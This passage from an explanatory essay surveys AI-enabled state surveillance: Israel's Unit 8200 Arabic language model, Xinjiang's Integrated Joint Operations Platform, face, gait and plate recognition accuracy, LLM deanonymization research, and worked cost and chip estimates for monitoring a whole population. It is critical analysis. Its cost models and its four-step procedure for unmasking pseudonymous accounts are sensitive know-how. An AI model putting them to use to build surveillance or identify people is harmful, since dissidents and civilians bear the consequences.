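The unit already had software to interpret some of this material. One system, "noisy message", collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one is. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025), smaller language models transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and pick out people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking".

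The sources said that these models had significantly increased the number of arrests. According to them, commanders in the West Bank used to depend on the unit's language centers for translated material, but can now read it in Hebrew and choose suspects from a growing list in each town. One source said that a division commander might simply want 100 arrests a month. If the sources are right, software has eased a shortage of linguists that once limited how many people the army could suspect, although soldiers still make the arrests.

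The large model project began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the army set up a team to explore the technology. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture that the team had imagined replacing all intelligence officers with AI agents that would read everything every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. But existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official letters, not the dialects people speak at home.

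So the unit trained its own model, with help from reservists who worked at Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. One source put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The Jerusalem Post adds that it included Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. Mass collection thus supplied training data for the model that would interpret the intercepts, and even calls of no intelligence value were useful. A security source gave the example of someone telling a friend to come outside because they are waiting by the school, which is worthless to an analyst but "gold" for a model that has to learn how people talk.

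The model was meant to answer officers' questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024. +972 Magazine could not determine whether the army had deployed it, and no error rate is public. The army said only that professionals use such tools in a rigorous process, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

An older program, Lavender, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as likely militants because they shared characteristics with known ones. +972 Magazine reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and its sources described the human check as a "rubber stamp". Lavender classified people rather than conversations, so its error rate does not show how accurate the language models are.

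The documentary *NAZA* raised the question of human checks again in September 2026. Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures describe in the film how the army combined surveillance of Gaza's whole telephone network with AI to choose people to kill. Security officials disputed part of this in Elisha Ben Kimon's *The technology at the center of the NAZA storm* (2026), published in Hebrew by the Israeli news site ynet. They confirmed that algorithms help to incriminate targets, but said that at least two people handle each case before a strike. The two accounts can both be true, because an officer can approve a target without examining the evidence.

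The unit may also identify speakers by voiceprint, but this is less certain. In the 1990s, Israel used human experts to confirm who was speaking on a call. Sarah Fathallah argues in "Captive Voices", a chapter in a June 2026 book from the Palestinian digital rights organization 7amleh, that the volume of recordings now makes automated identification likely. She points to a 2020 study in which Israel's Defense Ministry analyzed the voices of COVID-19 patients. That study shows that Israel had the technical skill, but it was unrelated to intelligence work.

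Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. In September 2025, it ended the unit's access to some of its technology because the unit had broken its terms of service, according to a Guardian article excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplied other products to the Defense Ministry. Losing access made storage harder for the unit but did not affect models running on the army's own machines.

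### What is known about other services

Other intelligence agencies have disclosed much less. The CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT to analyze public sources, and British agencies are developing their own LLMs. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their services used AI to summarize, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements to infer how intelligence agencies use AI. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the software can likely analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Much of this is inference. Its finding that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules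 that would otherwise apply to AI is better supported. It also cites reports from early 2025 that the US government was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts under a program called "Catch and Revoke". A government can give public posts directly to an LLM, without interception or speech recognition.

### Requests from China to ChatGPT

Since February 2025, OpenAI has published several cases in which people apparently connected to the Chinese state asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes the first. The operators used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West.

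OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two more cases. One user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were traveling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency had used either system.

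OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that used vocabulary resembling that of China's police. They asked ChatGPT to design a system that would follow "key persons" on social media, automatically download their videos, analyze the content and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it.

These cases are good evidence that officials or their contractors want automated interpretation, but weak evidence of what they already have. OpenAI sees only its own users, and a police force with a working system has little reason to ask an American chatbot how to build one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes some evidence of AI use outside the company's products. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and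 abroad. The reports mentioned mostly Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. They also suggested that at least several hundred staff worked on the campaign alongside the AI.

### Where the chain breaks

Encryption stops automated listening and reading at the first step, collection. Unit 8200 can collect ordinary telephone calls because Palestinian networks depend on infrastructure and equipment that Israel controls or has to approve. When two people use an app with end-to-end encryption, which only their own devices can decrypt, a tap on the network reveals the time and size of the transmission but not the words. To get the words, the state has to break into a phone, plant an informant in the conversation, or push people toward an app that it can read.

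People can also leave their phones at home and talk on a walk in the woods. But microphones are now in many more places. Schneier pointed out in 2023 that voice assistants were already listening all the time, although the companies were not saving the conversations. Walla's Hebrew article *The AI will listen to every word* (2026) reports that an American organization plans to use AI to detect incitement and antisemitism in Gaza's schools. If the plan goes ahead, software will monitor what teachers say in class as well as what people say on the telephone.

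Ambiguity is harder to overcome with better equipment. The garden party is recognizable as code because the aunt has no garden. If she had one and held a party there every June, neither a human reader nor an LLM could tell from the words alone that this year's party was a meeting. Only an informant who was present when the family agreed on the code could tell.

Finally, the software sometimes produces false text. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found that about 1 percent of transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with people who paused for long periods. Newer systems may make this error less often, but an LLM can add false statements when it summarizes. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, warned of this when he discussed intelligence uses with +972 Magazine.

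An invented sentence in a call summary reads as fluently as a true one, so the only sure way to catch it is to replay the call. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* reports that the unit typically kept its audio for about a month. If a summary is kept after the recording is deleted, an officer who doubts it can no longer check it against the call.

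## Automated watching and the linking of records

A telephone tap records only what people say. Secret police used to have several officers follow a single target, on foot and in cars, to learn where the person went and whom they met. Cameras, license plate readers and phones now record most people's movements in a modern city, and software can turn the recordings into a list of names, places and times.

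### How software recognizes a face

Face recognition software first finds the faces in an image and aligns them so that the eyes and mouths are in the same place. A neural network then converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face as a voiceprint represents a voice. The software compares this embedding with those in a gallery, a database of embeddings made from pictures of known people, such as passport photographs or mugshots. It counts a similarity score above a chosen threshold as a match.

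The threshold also determines how much work is left for people. *Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), a talk on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two kinds of search. In an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of similar faces, say eight, and a person decides whether any of them matches. In "lights out" identification, the software returns only faces that score above the threshold, and nobody reviews them.

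Facial recognition software saves a lot of labor even with a reviewer. Grother estimates that a human can handle roughly 5,000 faces, while software can search a gallery of any size if there are enough computers. He added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. The algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, for photographs that included one taken in full profile ten years later, but nearly all of them failed on a few of his other pictures.

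### Accuracy in tests and on the street

Face recognition software now rarely fails on cooperative subjects. Grother, Ngan and Watson report in *NIST Symposium* that software from Rank One, an American developer, missed 31 percent of the people it should have found in a gallery of 1.6 million in 2018 and under 0.3 percent in 2023. The threshold in both years allowed a false match in one of every 100 searches for someone who was not in the gallery.

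Poor image quality hinders face recognition less than it used to. In a NIST round described in Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the eleventh-place company's algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches that compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. But the test set no minimum score for a match, so a search for someone not in the database would also have returned a candidate. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) finds that accuracy on mugshots has barely changed in three years, because few errors remain, while accuracy on difficult images is still improving quickly. Several algorithms now rank the right person first about 95 percent of the time from a profile view. Klare works for Rank One, a face recognition vendor, but he bases the comparison on NIST's public results.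 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, reported in August that its errors in NIST's test of visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since 2025.

People on a street do not pose, and their faces may be small, blurred or turned down toward a phone. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran the best face recognition algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage of moving people.

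| Scene | Faces in gallery | False matches allowed | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| News footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The test setting most like a railway station or shopping street is the concourse, where the best software now misses one person in twenty. A state that films people at many points each day can tolerate that error rate, since somebody whom one camera misses will soon pass another. However, the test had only 50 actors, and its gallery held only about as many faces as a small town has people.

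Distance still helps people avoid recognition. Hom and colleagues report that software can recognize cooperative subjects through a long lens at 300 meters, but that accuracy drops sharply at 650 meters and beyond. Grother warns that very small faces can also cause false matches, because an image of 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score for the wrong person.

Masks hindered face recognition for a short time. When NIST drew digital masks on photographs in July 2020, the error rates of some otherwise good algorithms rose to between 5 and 50 percent. Developers adapted their software to covered faces, and by the end of that year NIST had measured improvement.

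Gallery size has little effect on misses. SecureIDNews' *NIST* reports an early finding that a gallery ten times larger, 1.6 million faces instead of 160,000, raised the miss rate only about 1.2 times. It has a much larger effect on false matches. If two different people score above the threshold with probability *f*, a search for a stranger among *N* faces returns at least one false match with probability

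1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million, the chance of a false match is about 5 percent in a gallery of 48,000 faces. In a gallery of 12 million, a false match is almost certain, and a search returns twelve on average. To keep false matches to one search in 100, the operator of the larger gallery needs a threshold that two strangers pass less than once in a billion comparisons. The formula treats comparisons as independent, which makes the software look more accurate than it is, because galleries contain twins and sisters.

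An average can also hide large differences between groups. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a threshold set to produce a false match in one of every 500 searches, produced one in every 16 for East Asian women. Aging is another source of error. Clearview AI's software missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when it searched for them ten years after their gallery photographs were taken in their early teens.

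### Gait, license plates and phones

Gait recognition identifies people by their walk, so it can work from behind or when a face is covered. The software extracts a person's silhouette from each frame and converts the sequence into an embedding. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using gait recognition software from a company called Watrix, which said it worked from up to 50 meters away.

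Gait recognition has worked much better in the laboratory than outdoors. *OpenGait* (2023), by Chao Fan and colleagues, tested one model on several public collections of video. The model ranked the right person first about 98 percent of the time when people walked normally indoors, 77 percent when they had put on a coat, and 60 to 65 percent in two collections filmed in everyday surroundings. At that level of accuracy, gait can support an identification but is too weak to be the only evidence for one.

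License plates are far easier to read than faces because they are designed to be legible. A roadside camera photographs each plate, and software converts it to text and stores it with the time and place. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the American company Flock Safety has such cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and many of the cameras belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. Law enforcement users must record a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to audit. A plate identifies only the car, so the police still have to work out who was driving.

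Most people carry a better tracking device, a mobile phone. It has to connect through a nearby antenna to receive calls, so the operator holds a rough record of its owner's movements. These records identify people even with the names removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a mobile phone dataset. Leaving the phone at home avoids this, but its absence can itself attract attention, as it did in Xinjiang.

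### Searching and watching video

Face recognition can identify who was on a street but not what they were doing. Somebody used to have to watch the screen to find that out, and people are bad at this. In a 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote that after 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention had fallen well below an acceptable level. Earlier software could raise an alarm when something crossed a line or stayed in one place, but a person had to define each rule, and a dog or a shadow could set off the alarm.

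Developers train video-language models on huge numbers of captioned pictures and clips, until a picture and its description produce similar embeddings. A program can use such a model to index months of footage in advance. When an officer types "two men unloading a printer from a white van", the program retrieves the frames whose embeddings are closest to that sentence. The officer doesn't need a name or a face, and nobody needs to have set up the system to look for printers.

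A larger model can also describe a clip and answer questions about it. An operator can give it a standing instruction, such as to report anyone handing out leaflets, instead of writing a rule about lines and pixels. The model usually examines only a sample of frames, because processing all of them would take a lot of computing power. At one frame per second, it may miss a note changing hands. It can also confuse who did what in a crowd, or mistake one ordinary act for another that looks the same.

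Most published tests concern crime. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), by Luca Zanella and colleagues, used one model to caption frames from surveillance videos and another to rate how suspicious each caption sounded. The system had no training on examples of crimes. Given a random frame from a robbery, fight or similar event and a random ordinary frame, it rated the first as more suspicious about 80 percent of the time. A 2025 method called VERA reached about 87 percent. Both used much weaker models than those of late 2026, so current systems probably do better.

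Any viewer can recognize a fight, but a political meeting looks like six people having tea. Better image recognition will not solve this problem, because the software has to know who the six people are, and that information comes from other records.

### One file per person

Record linkage means working out which entries in different databases belong to the same person. It is easiest when the databases share an identifier. If people must show an identity card to buy a SIM card, buy a train ticket or book a hotel room, the card number links all three records. Companies create such links too. Ball points out that a person who connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or uses X to log in to a delivery service once, has tied an anonymous account to a name and possibly a home address.

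Software can link records that share no identifier by combining coincidences. Suppose a car's owner has their phone with them on 80 percent of drives, and an unrelated phone passes a checkpoint in the same minute as the car once in 1,000 times. Each time a phone and the car pass together, the odds that they belong to the same person rise by a factor of 800 (0.8 / 0.001). Three independent coincidences raise the odds by a factor of 512 million. Real coincidences are less independent, since a neighbor with the same commute will pass the same checkpoints every morning.

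Linking records makes each source more accurate. If a camera system has a list of the 500 phones near a station entrance, it can compare a face with the phones' owners instead of with 12 million people, and false matches almost disappear. But linking also spreads mistakes. A wrong link can put one person's purchases, journeys and friends into someone else's file, where later searches will return them as facts about the wrong person.

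Moscow shows how police can repurpose a linked system. The city introduced Sfera, its metro's face recognition system, as a convenience for paying fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that Sfera also draws on passport and municipal databases, and that by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many residents who had protested before said police arrested them ahead of large public holidays, when no protest had begun.

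### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The most closely studied system of linked records is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use to monitor Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China. The government regards the Uyghurs and other Muslims who live there as a security threat. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that connected officers to the platform, examined its code with Cure53, a German security company, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

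The platform collected data from cameras, some with face recognition, from checkpoints that scanned identity cards and license plates, and from devices that recorded the identifying numbers of nearby phones. It also took in records of vehicles, electricity use, health, family planning and banking. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, it was also connected to databases of second-hand cars. Officials visited homes and entered much of the rest by hand, including residents' height, blood type, religious practice and relatives abroad.

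The app's code listed 36 types of person who deserved attention. Some of the behavior that could bring a person under suspicion was as follows:

- using an unusual amount of electricity
- having a phone that went offline, or using one registered to somebody else
- installing a VPN, WhatsApp or another of 51 listed network tools
- leaving one's registered area without permission
- avoiding the front door, or seldom talking to neighbors
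- collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm"

When a household used more electricity than the platform treated as normal, the platform sent a task to a local officer's phone. The officer went to the house, asked about the increase and chose a reason in the app, such as new appliances or renovation. The officer also recorded whether the case needed further investigation, which could include a search of the person's phone. Superiors could see whether officers completed their tasks, and the system scored the officers on this.

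Little of this required advanced AI. Cameras used machine learning to recognize faces and license plates, but both Human Rights Watch and *From Democracies to Autocracies* concluded that the system flagged people as suspicious using simple "if A, then B" rules. These rules automated triage but created a lot of follow-up work, since every alert sent an officer to somebody's door. Human Rights Watch had access to the app but not the central system, so it may have missed more elaborate analysis there.

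Leaked documents later showed how officials acted on the alerts. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a police bulletin covering one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list from Aksu prefecture of more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged, mostly for lawful behavior such as studying the Quran or having relatives abroad.

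The platform is apparently still in use. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which relied mainly on sources collected in the summer of 2025, lists it among the systems that are still expanding. The Chinese government has never published results from the platform's pilot phase, and outsiders do not know whether language models now do any of the work that fixed rules did in 2017. There is also no public estimate of how many of the people it flagged had planned violence, and the police may have little interest in finding out, since they detain people for using WhatsApp.

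### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Xinjiang's police could link records because nearly all of them carried an identity number. Posts written under a pseudonym have no such number, and until recently a skilled investigator needed hours to work out who had written them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether LLMs could identify the authors instead.

Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An LLM agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the summary. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 percent (its recall). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to guess in most of the others, so 90 percent of its answers were right (its precision).

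Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. AI lowered the price of identifying someone, but Lermen and colleagues stress that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would, such as a former employer, a city and an unusual hobby.

To measure performance on a larger scale, they built a fixed procedure in four steps:

1. An LLM extracts revealing details from a user's posts.
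2. A search program converts the details to an embedding and finds the most similar profiles.
3. A stronger model compares the leading candidates and picks one, or none.
4. A confidence score decides whether to give the answer or withhold it.

They used this procedure to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, it found 45 percent of the matches in the main test and 33 percent in a separate test of how size affected results. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent. The share of matches found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, and Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would still be about 27 percent with 100 million candidates, at 90 percent precision.

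These results probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, and even with names removed, their posts revealed a lot about their careers. In a harder test, which matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums, recall was only 2.8 percent at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, it was 3 percent for users with one film in common and 48 percent for those with ten or more. People become easier to identify the more they write, which is a problem for anyone trying to build an audience under a pseudonym.

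Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, their method would find 9 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision. This estimate needs caution because it requires the method to wrongly name only about one in a million people who had no match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate.

A government often has simpler ways to identify a critic. China requires users of its own platforms to register with their real identity, so police there can ask the company who wrote a post. LLMs would help police most in identifying critics who write on foreign platforms, where they cannot demand the records. AI companies could try to block requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would work, because steps such as summarizing a profile and ranking search results each look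 harmless on their own.

### Emotion and intent

Some companies claim that their software can tell from a person's face what the person feels or plans to do. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that software can identify faces. A face recognition system has a correct answer to learn from, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Emotion software usually learns from photographs that people have labeled "angry" or "afraid", so at best it learns to guess how a viewer would label an expression.

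*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found that facial expressions don't reliably show what people feel. On average, people scowled less than about 30 percent of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled when they were concentrating or had a stomach ache. Software that detected every scowl would therefore miss most anger and mislabel many people as angry when they were only concentrating. Expressions also vary with culture and situation, so more photographs would not solve the problem.

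Intent is even harder to detect. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on officers who watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behavior no better than chance, or only slightly better. Software might notice movements that people overlook, but it would need reliable examples of bad intent to learn from, and attackers are too rare to provide many.

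Police in Xinjiang have tried emotion recognition anyway. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed cameras in police stations there that analyzed tiny changes in facial expressions and skin pores and charted the person's state of mind. The people tested were Uyghurs strapped into restraint chairs, who had reason to look anxious whether or not they had done anything wrong. Even if the software detected their anxiety correctly, that would not show guilt, but an officer looking for grounds to hold someone could still use the chart.

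## What monitoring a whole population would cost

A government that wants software to listen to everyone has to pay for transcription, for a language model to read the transcripts, and for the equipment and staff around them. Companies price language models by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. The yearly bill is then approximately

365 × *P* × *h* × (*a* + *t* × *p*) + *C* + *S* + *M* + *F*

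where

- *P* is the number of people
- *h* is the hours of speech the state records from each person per day
- *a* is the price of transcribing one hour
- *t* is the number of tokens in an hour of speech, and *p* the price of one token
- *C* is the yearly cost of cameras and similar equipment, *S* of storage and *M* of maintenance
- *F* is the pay of the people who follow up what the software finds

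People speak at about 150 words a minute. An hour of speech is therefore about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens.

### East Germany with a phone in every pocket

If a country had East Germany's 16 million inhabitants, all with phones, and the state recorded one hour of each person's speech per day, hearing it all would take two million listeners working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the state would need about 2.9 million employees, more than one inhabitant in six and 32 times the staff of the Stasi.

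Most of the saving comes from having a language model read the transcripts. With transcription alone, the service would still need 1.2 million readers on duty each day, because someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 36 minutes to read an hour of speech.

The transcripts come to 192 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read them for about $19,000 a day, or $7 million a year. Transcribing the audio would cost 33 times as much, at $640,000 a day or about $234 million a year, assuming an illustrative price of $0.04 per hour of audio.

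But $0.10 is well below what a typical model cost in 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published average prices in October. JRJ's *Daily token consumption in China reached about 500 trillion in June 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary in Chinese, gives an average of 13.46 yuan (roughly $2) for Chinese models and about 117.8 yuan (roughly $18) for typical foreign models released in 2026. Both prices are presumably per million tokens, the usual unit. The table below uses them with the same illustrative transcription price, and assumes that a human listener costs $30,000 a year, or $15 an hour.

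| Who or what interprets the speech | Cost per hour of speech | Cost per year | Cost per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | $15 | $88 billion | $5,475 |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.04 | $241 million | $15 |
| Average Chinese model | $0.06 | $375 million | $23 |
| Typical foreign model | $0.25 | $1.5 billion | $92 |

Using a model that costs almost nine times as much per token only quadruples the total cost, because the cost of transcription stays the same. The state could save money by discarding duplicates. When two inhabitants call each other, it records the same conversation from both phones but has to process it only once.

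The Stasi's budget is hard to compare with costs in today's dollars because it was in East German marks, which had no free exchange rate. But at $30,000 each, its 91,000 employees would cost $2.7 billion a year. Automated listening to an hour a day from everyone would cost about a seventh of that with the average Chinese model, and a little over half with the typical foreign model. The Stasi never came close to listening to that much, though its staff also guarded borders, ran informants and arrested people, which automated listening would not do.

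### Paying for context

These figures assume that the model reads each conversation once and on its own. It then couldn't detect that a family's "garden party" is code, because the evidence is in earlier calls. Reading nine earlier hours of a person's speech along with each new hour would increase the number of tokens tenfold, bringing the yearly token cost to about $1.4 billion with the average Chinese model and $12.4 billion with the typical foreign one.

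A government would probably avoid most of this expense by using two models. A cheap one could read everything for $7 million a year and pass the most suspicious 1 percent to an expensive one, which would read it along with the earlier calls for another $124 million. The better model would never receive anything the cheap one had missed. The Stasi's mail officers had a similar problem when they chose which letters to open by looking at the envelopes, though the cheap model would read every word.

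### Are prices falling?

Token prices rose in 2026. JRJ reports that the average price for Chinese models almost doubled from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025, after a two-year price war. In the worked example, this increase would raise the yearly bill for transcription and reading from about $305 million to $375 million.

In Xinhua's Korean-language *More than 140 trillion tokens a day* (2026), by contrast, Fang Lei, the chairman of the Chinese AI infrastructure company DataCanvas, says that token costs fell sharply over the past year and could fall to a thousandth of their present level within three years if the trend continues. Fang has an interest in saying so, but his account can be true even if prices have risen. A supplier's costs can fall while it charges more, and the average price also goes up when companies replace old models with more capable ones. Discounts also make the price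 trend harder to measure. *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and two other Chinese AI companies cut some prices by up to half for a shopping festival in November.

A surveillance service has little need for the newest model. Deciding whether a phone call mentions a protest is much easier than writing software, and a service can keep using an older model that does it well enough. It can also run a downloadable model on its own computers and pay for chips and electricity instead of paying an AI company per token.

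### Earlier estimates

Before language models, researchers had worked out how much cheaper it had become to follow people. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) started from *United States v. Jones*, a US Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took so many agents that the police rarely did it. Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated the costs.

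"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $131,000 for 2,600 working hours, or $50 an hour. It assumes that to follow someone secretly for long, police need a "surveillance box" of five agents, placed so that one can take over whichever way the target turns.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
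|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the operator Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper saved money because two agents could do the work of five, but they still had to follow the car. GPS cut costs much further because agents only had to attach the device and remove it. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy if it costs less than a tenth as much as the old one. GPS easily meets that test when compared with the beeper, though the beeper does not when compared with following a suspect in five cars.

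The phone figures come from the fees that American operators charged the police in 2009, which varied widely. T-Mobile charged $2,800 for the same 28 days. These fees are a poor guide to what it costs to look up a phone's location, and a dictatorship that controls its phone companies need not pay them. Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. Their estimates therefore show how cheap collection had become by 2014, but not the cost of the people still needed to work out what a suspect's journeys meant.

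In a thought experiment from 2019, everyone in the world wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to the cloud. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers in large monitoring stations look at anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output. The $140 is a guess at how far prices might fall, with no breakdown.

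Late-2026 prices make it possible to check the guess. At the average Chinese token price, $140 a year pays for transcribing and reading about six hours of speech per person per day, which is more than most people speak. Video costs far more. If a model examines one frame per second and each frame takes 250 tokens, 16 waking hours come to 14.4 million tokens, which would cost about $29 per person per day to interpret, or more than $10,000 a year. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, video would cost over $500 per person per year. For now, a state could afford to have software listen to everyone all day, but not to have it analyze continuous video of them in this way.

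### Storage, cameras and upkeep

Storage adds little to the cost of monitoring speech. Unit 8200's archive held about 200 million hours of audio in 11,500 terabytes, and at that rate the imaginary East Germany would record 920 terabytes a day. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, keeping each recording for a month would cost under $7 million a year, and keeping each for a year would cost about $81 million a year. Keeping a year of transcripts would cost only around $75,000 a year. A government therefore has a financial reason to delete the sound and keep the text, even though the sound is needed to check whether the software invented a sentence.

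Cameras add a different kind of cost because people have to maintain them. Suppose the country has one camera for every ten people, or 1.6 million. If each costs $500 to buy and install and lasts five years, the yearly cost is $160 million. If a worker can clean and check 20 cameras a day, cleaning each camera once a month takes 3,840 workers, who cost another $115 million a year. Even before repairs, electricity and network connections, the cameras cost almost three quarters as much as listening to everyone with the average Chinese model. These prices are assumptions, but wages would be a large part of the total under most other assumptions too.

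Expenses like these are the basis for Minxin Pei's objection that high technology saves no money. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that, besides the cleaning, the system needs regular updates to keep its linked data networks secure, and that these networks are prone to glitches. Local governments pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security spending, and they built much of the system when the economy was doing better. In the interview with Cheung, Pei adds that a slump would leave local governments with less money and, because of unemployment and discontent, more people to watch. He expects them to feel the strain first, and probably most, in the high-tech part of the system.

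Pei is probably right that total spending goes up. A government that replaces 100 listeners with software saves their wages, but software is a new expense for a government that never employed those listeners and now monitors everyone because it can. China is closer to the second case because its informants are mostly unpaid, so replacing one with a camera saves almost nothing. Comprehensive monitoring could still be affordable. In the example, cameras and cleaning come to about $17 per inhabitant per year, which a middle-income state could pay.

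The objection is also much weaker for phones than for cameras. People buy, charge and clean their own phones and replace them every few years, and their subscriptions pay for most of the network. A state that listens through phones therefore avoids most of the upkeep that Pei describes.

### Chips instead of clerks

Monitoring software needs chips, and the best ones are scarce, especially in China, where American export controls restrict supply. A chip shortage could limit monitoring as a shortage of human listeners once did, depending on how many chips the work takes.

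A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A mid-sized model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token. Processing 192 billion tokens a day takes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The usual unit of computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on low-precision numbers. If the chips reach 30 percent of their peak speed in practice, reading everyone's transcripts takes about 225 H100s. If one H100 can transcribe 1,000 hours of speech in an hour, transcription takes about 670 more, which brings the total for the whole country to about 900.

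Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. It holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. At the same cost and power per H100-equivalent, 900 of them would cost about $71 million and use just under 2 megawatts. That is less than a third of what the country would pay for one year of transcription at $0.04 an hour, so a state with its own computers could probably listen for much less than the table suggests.

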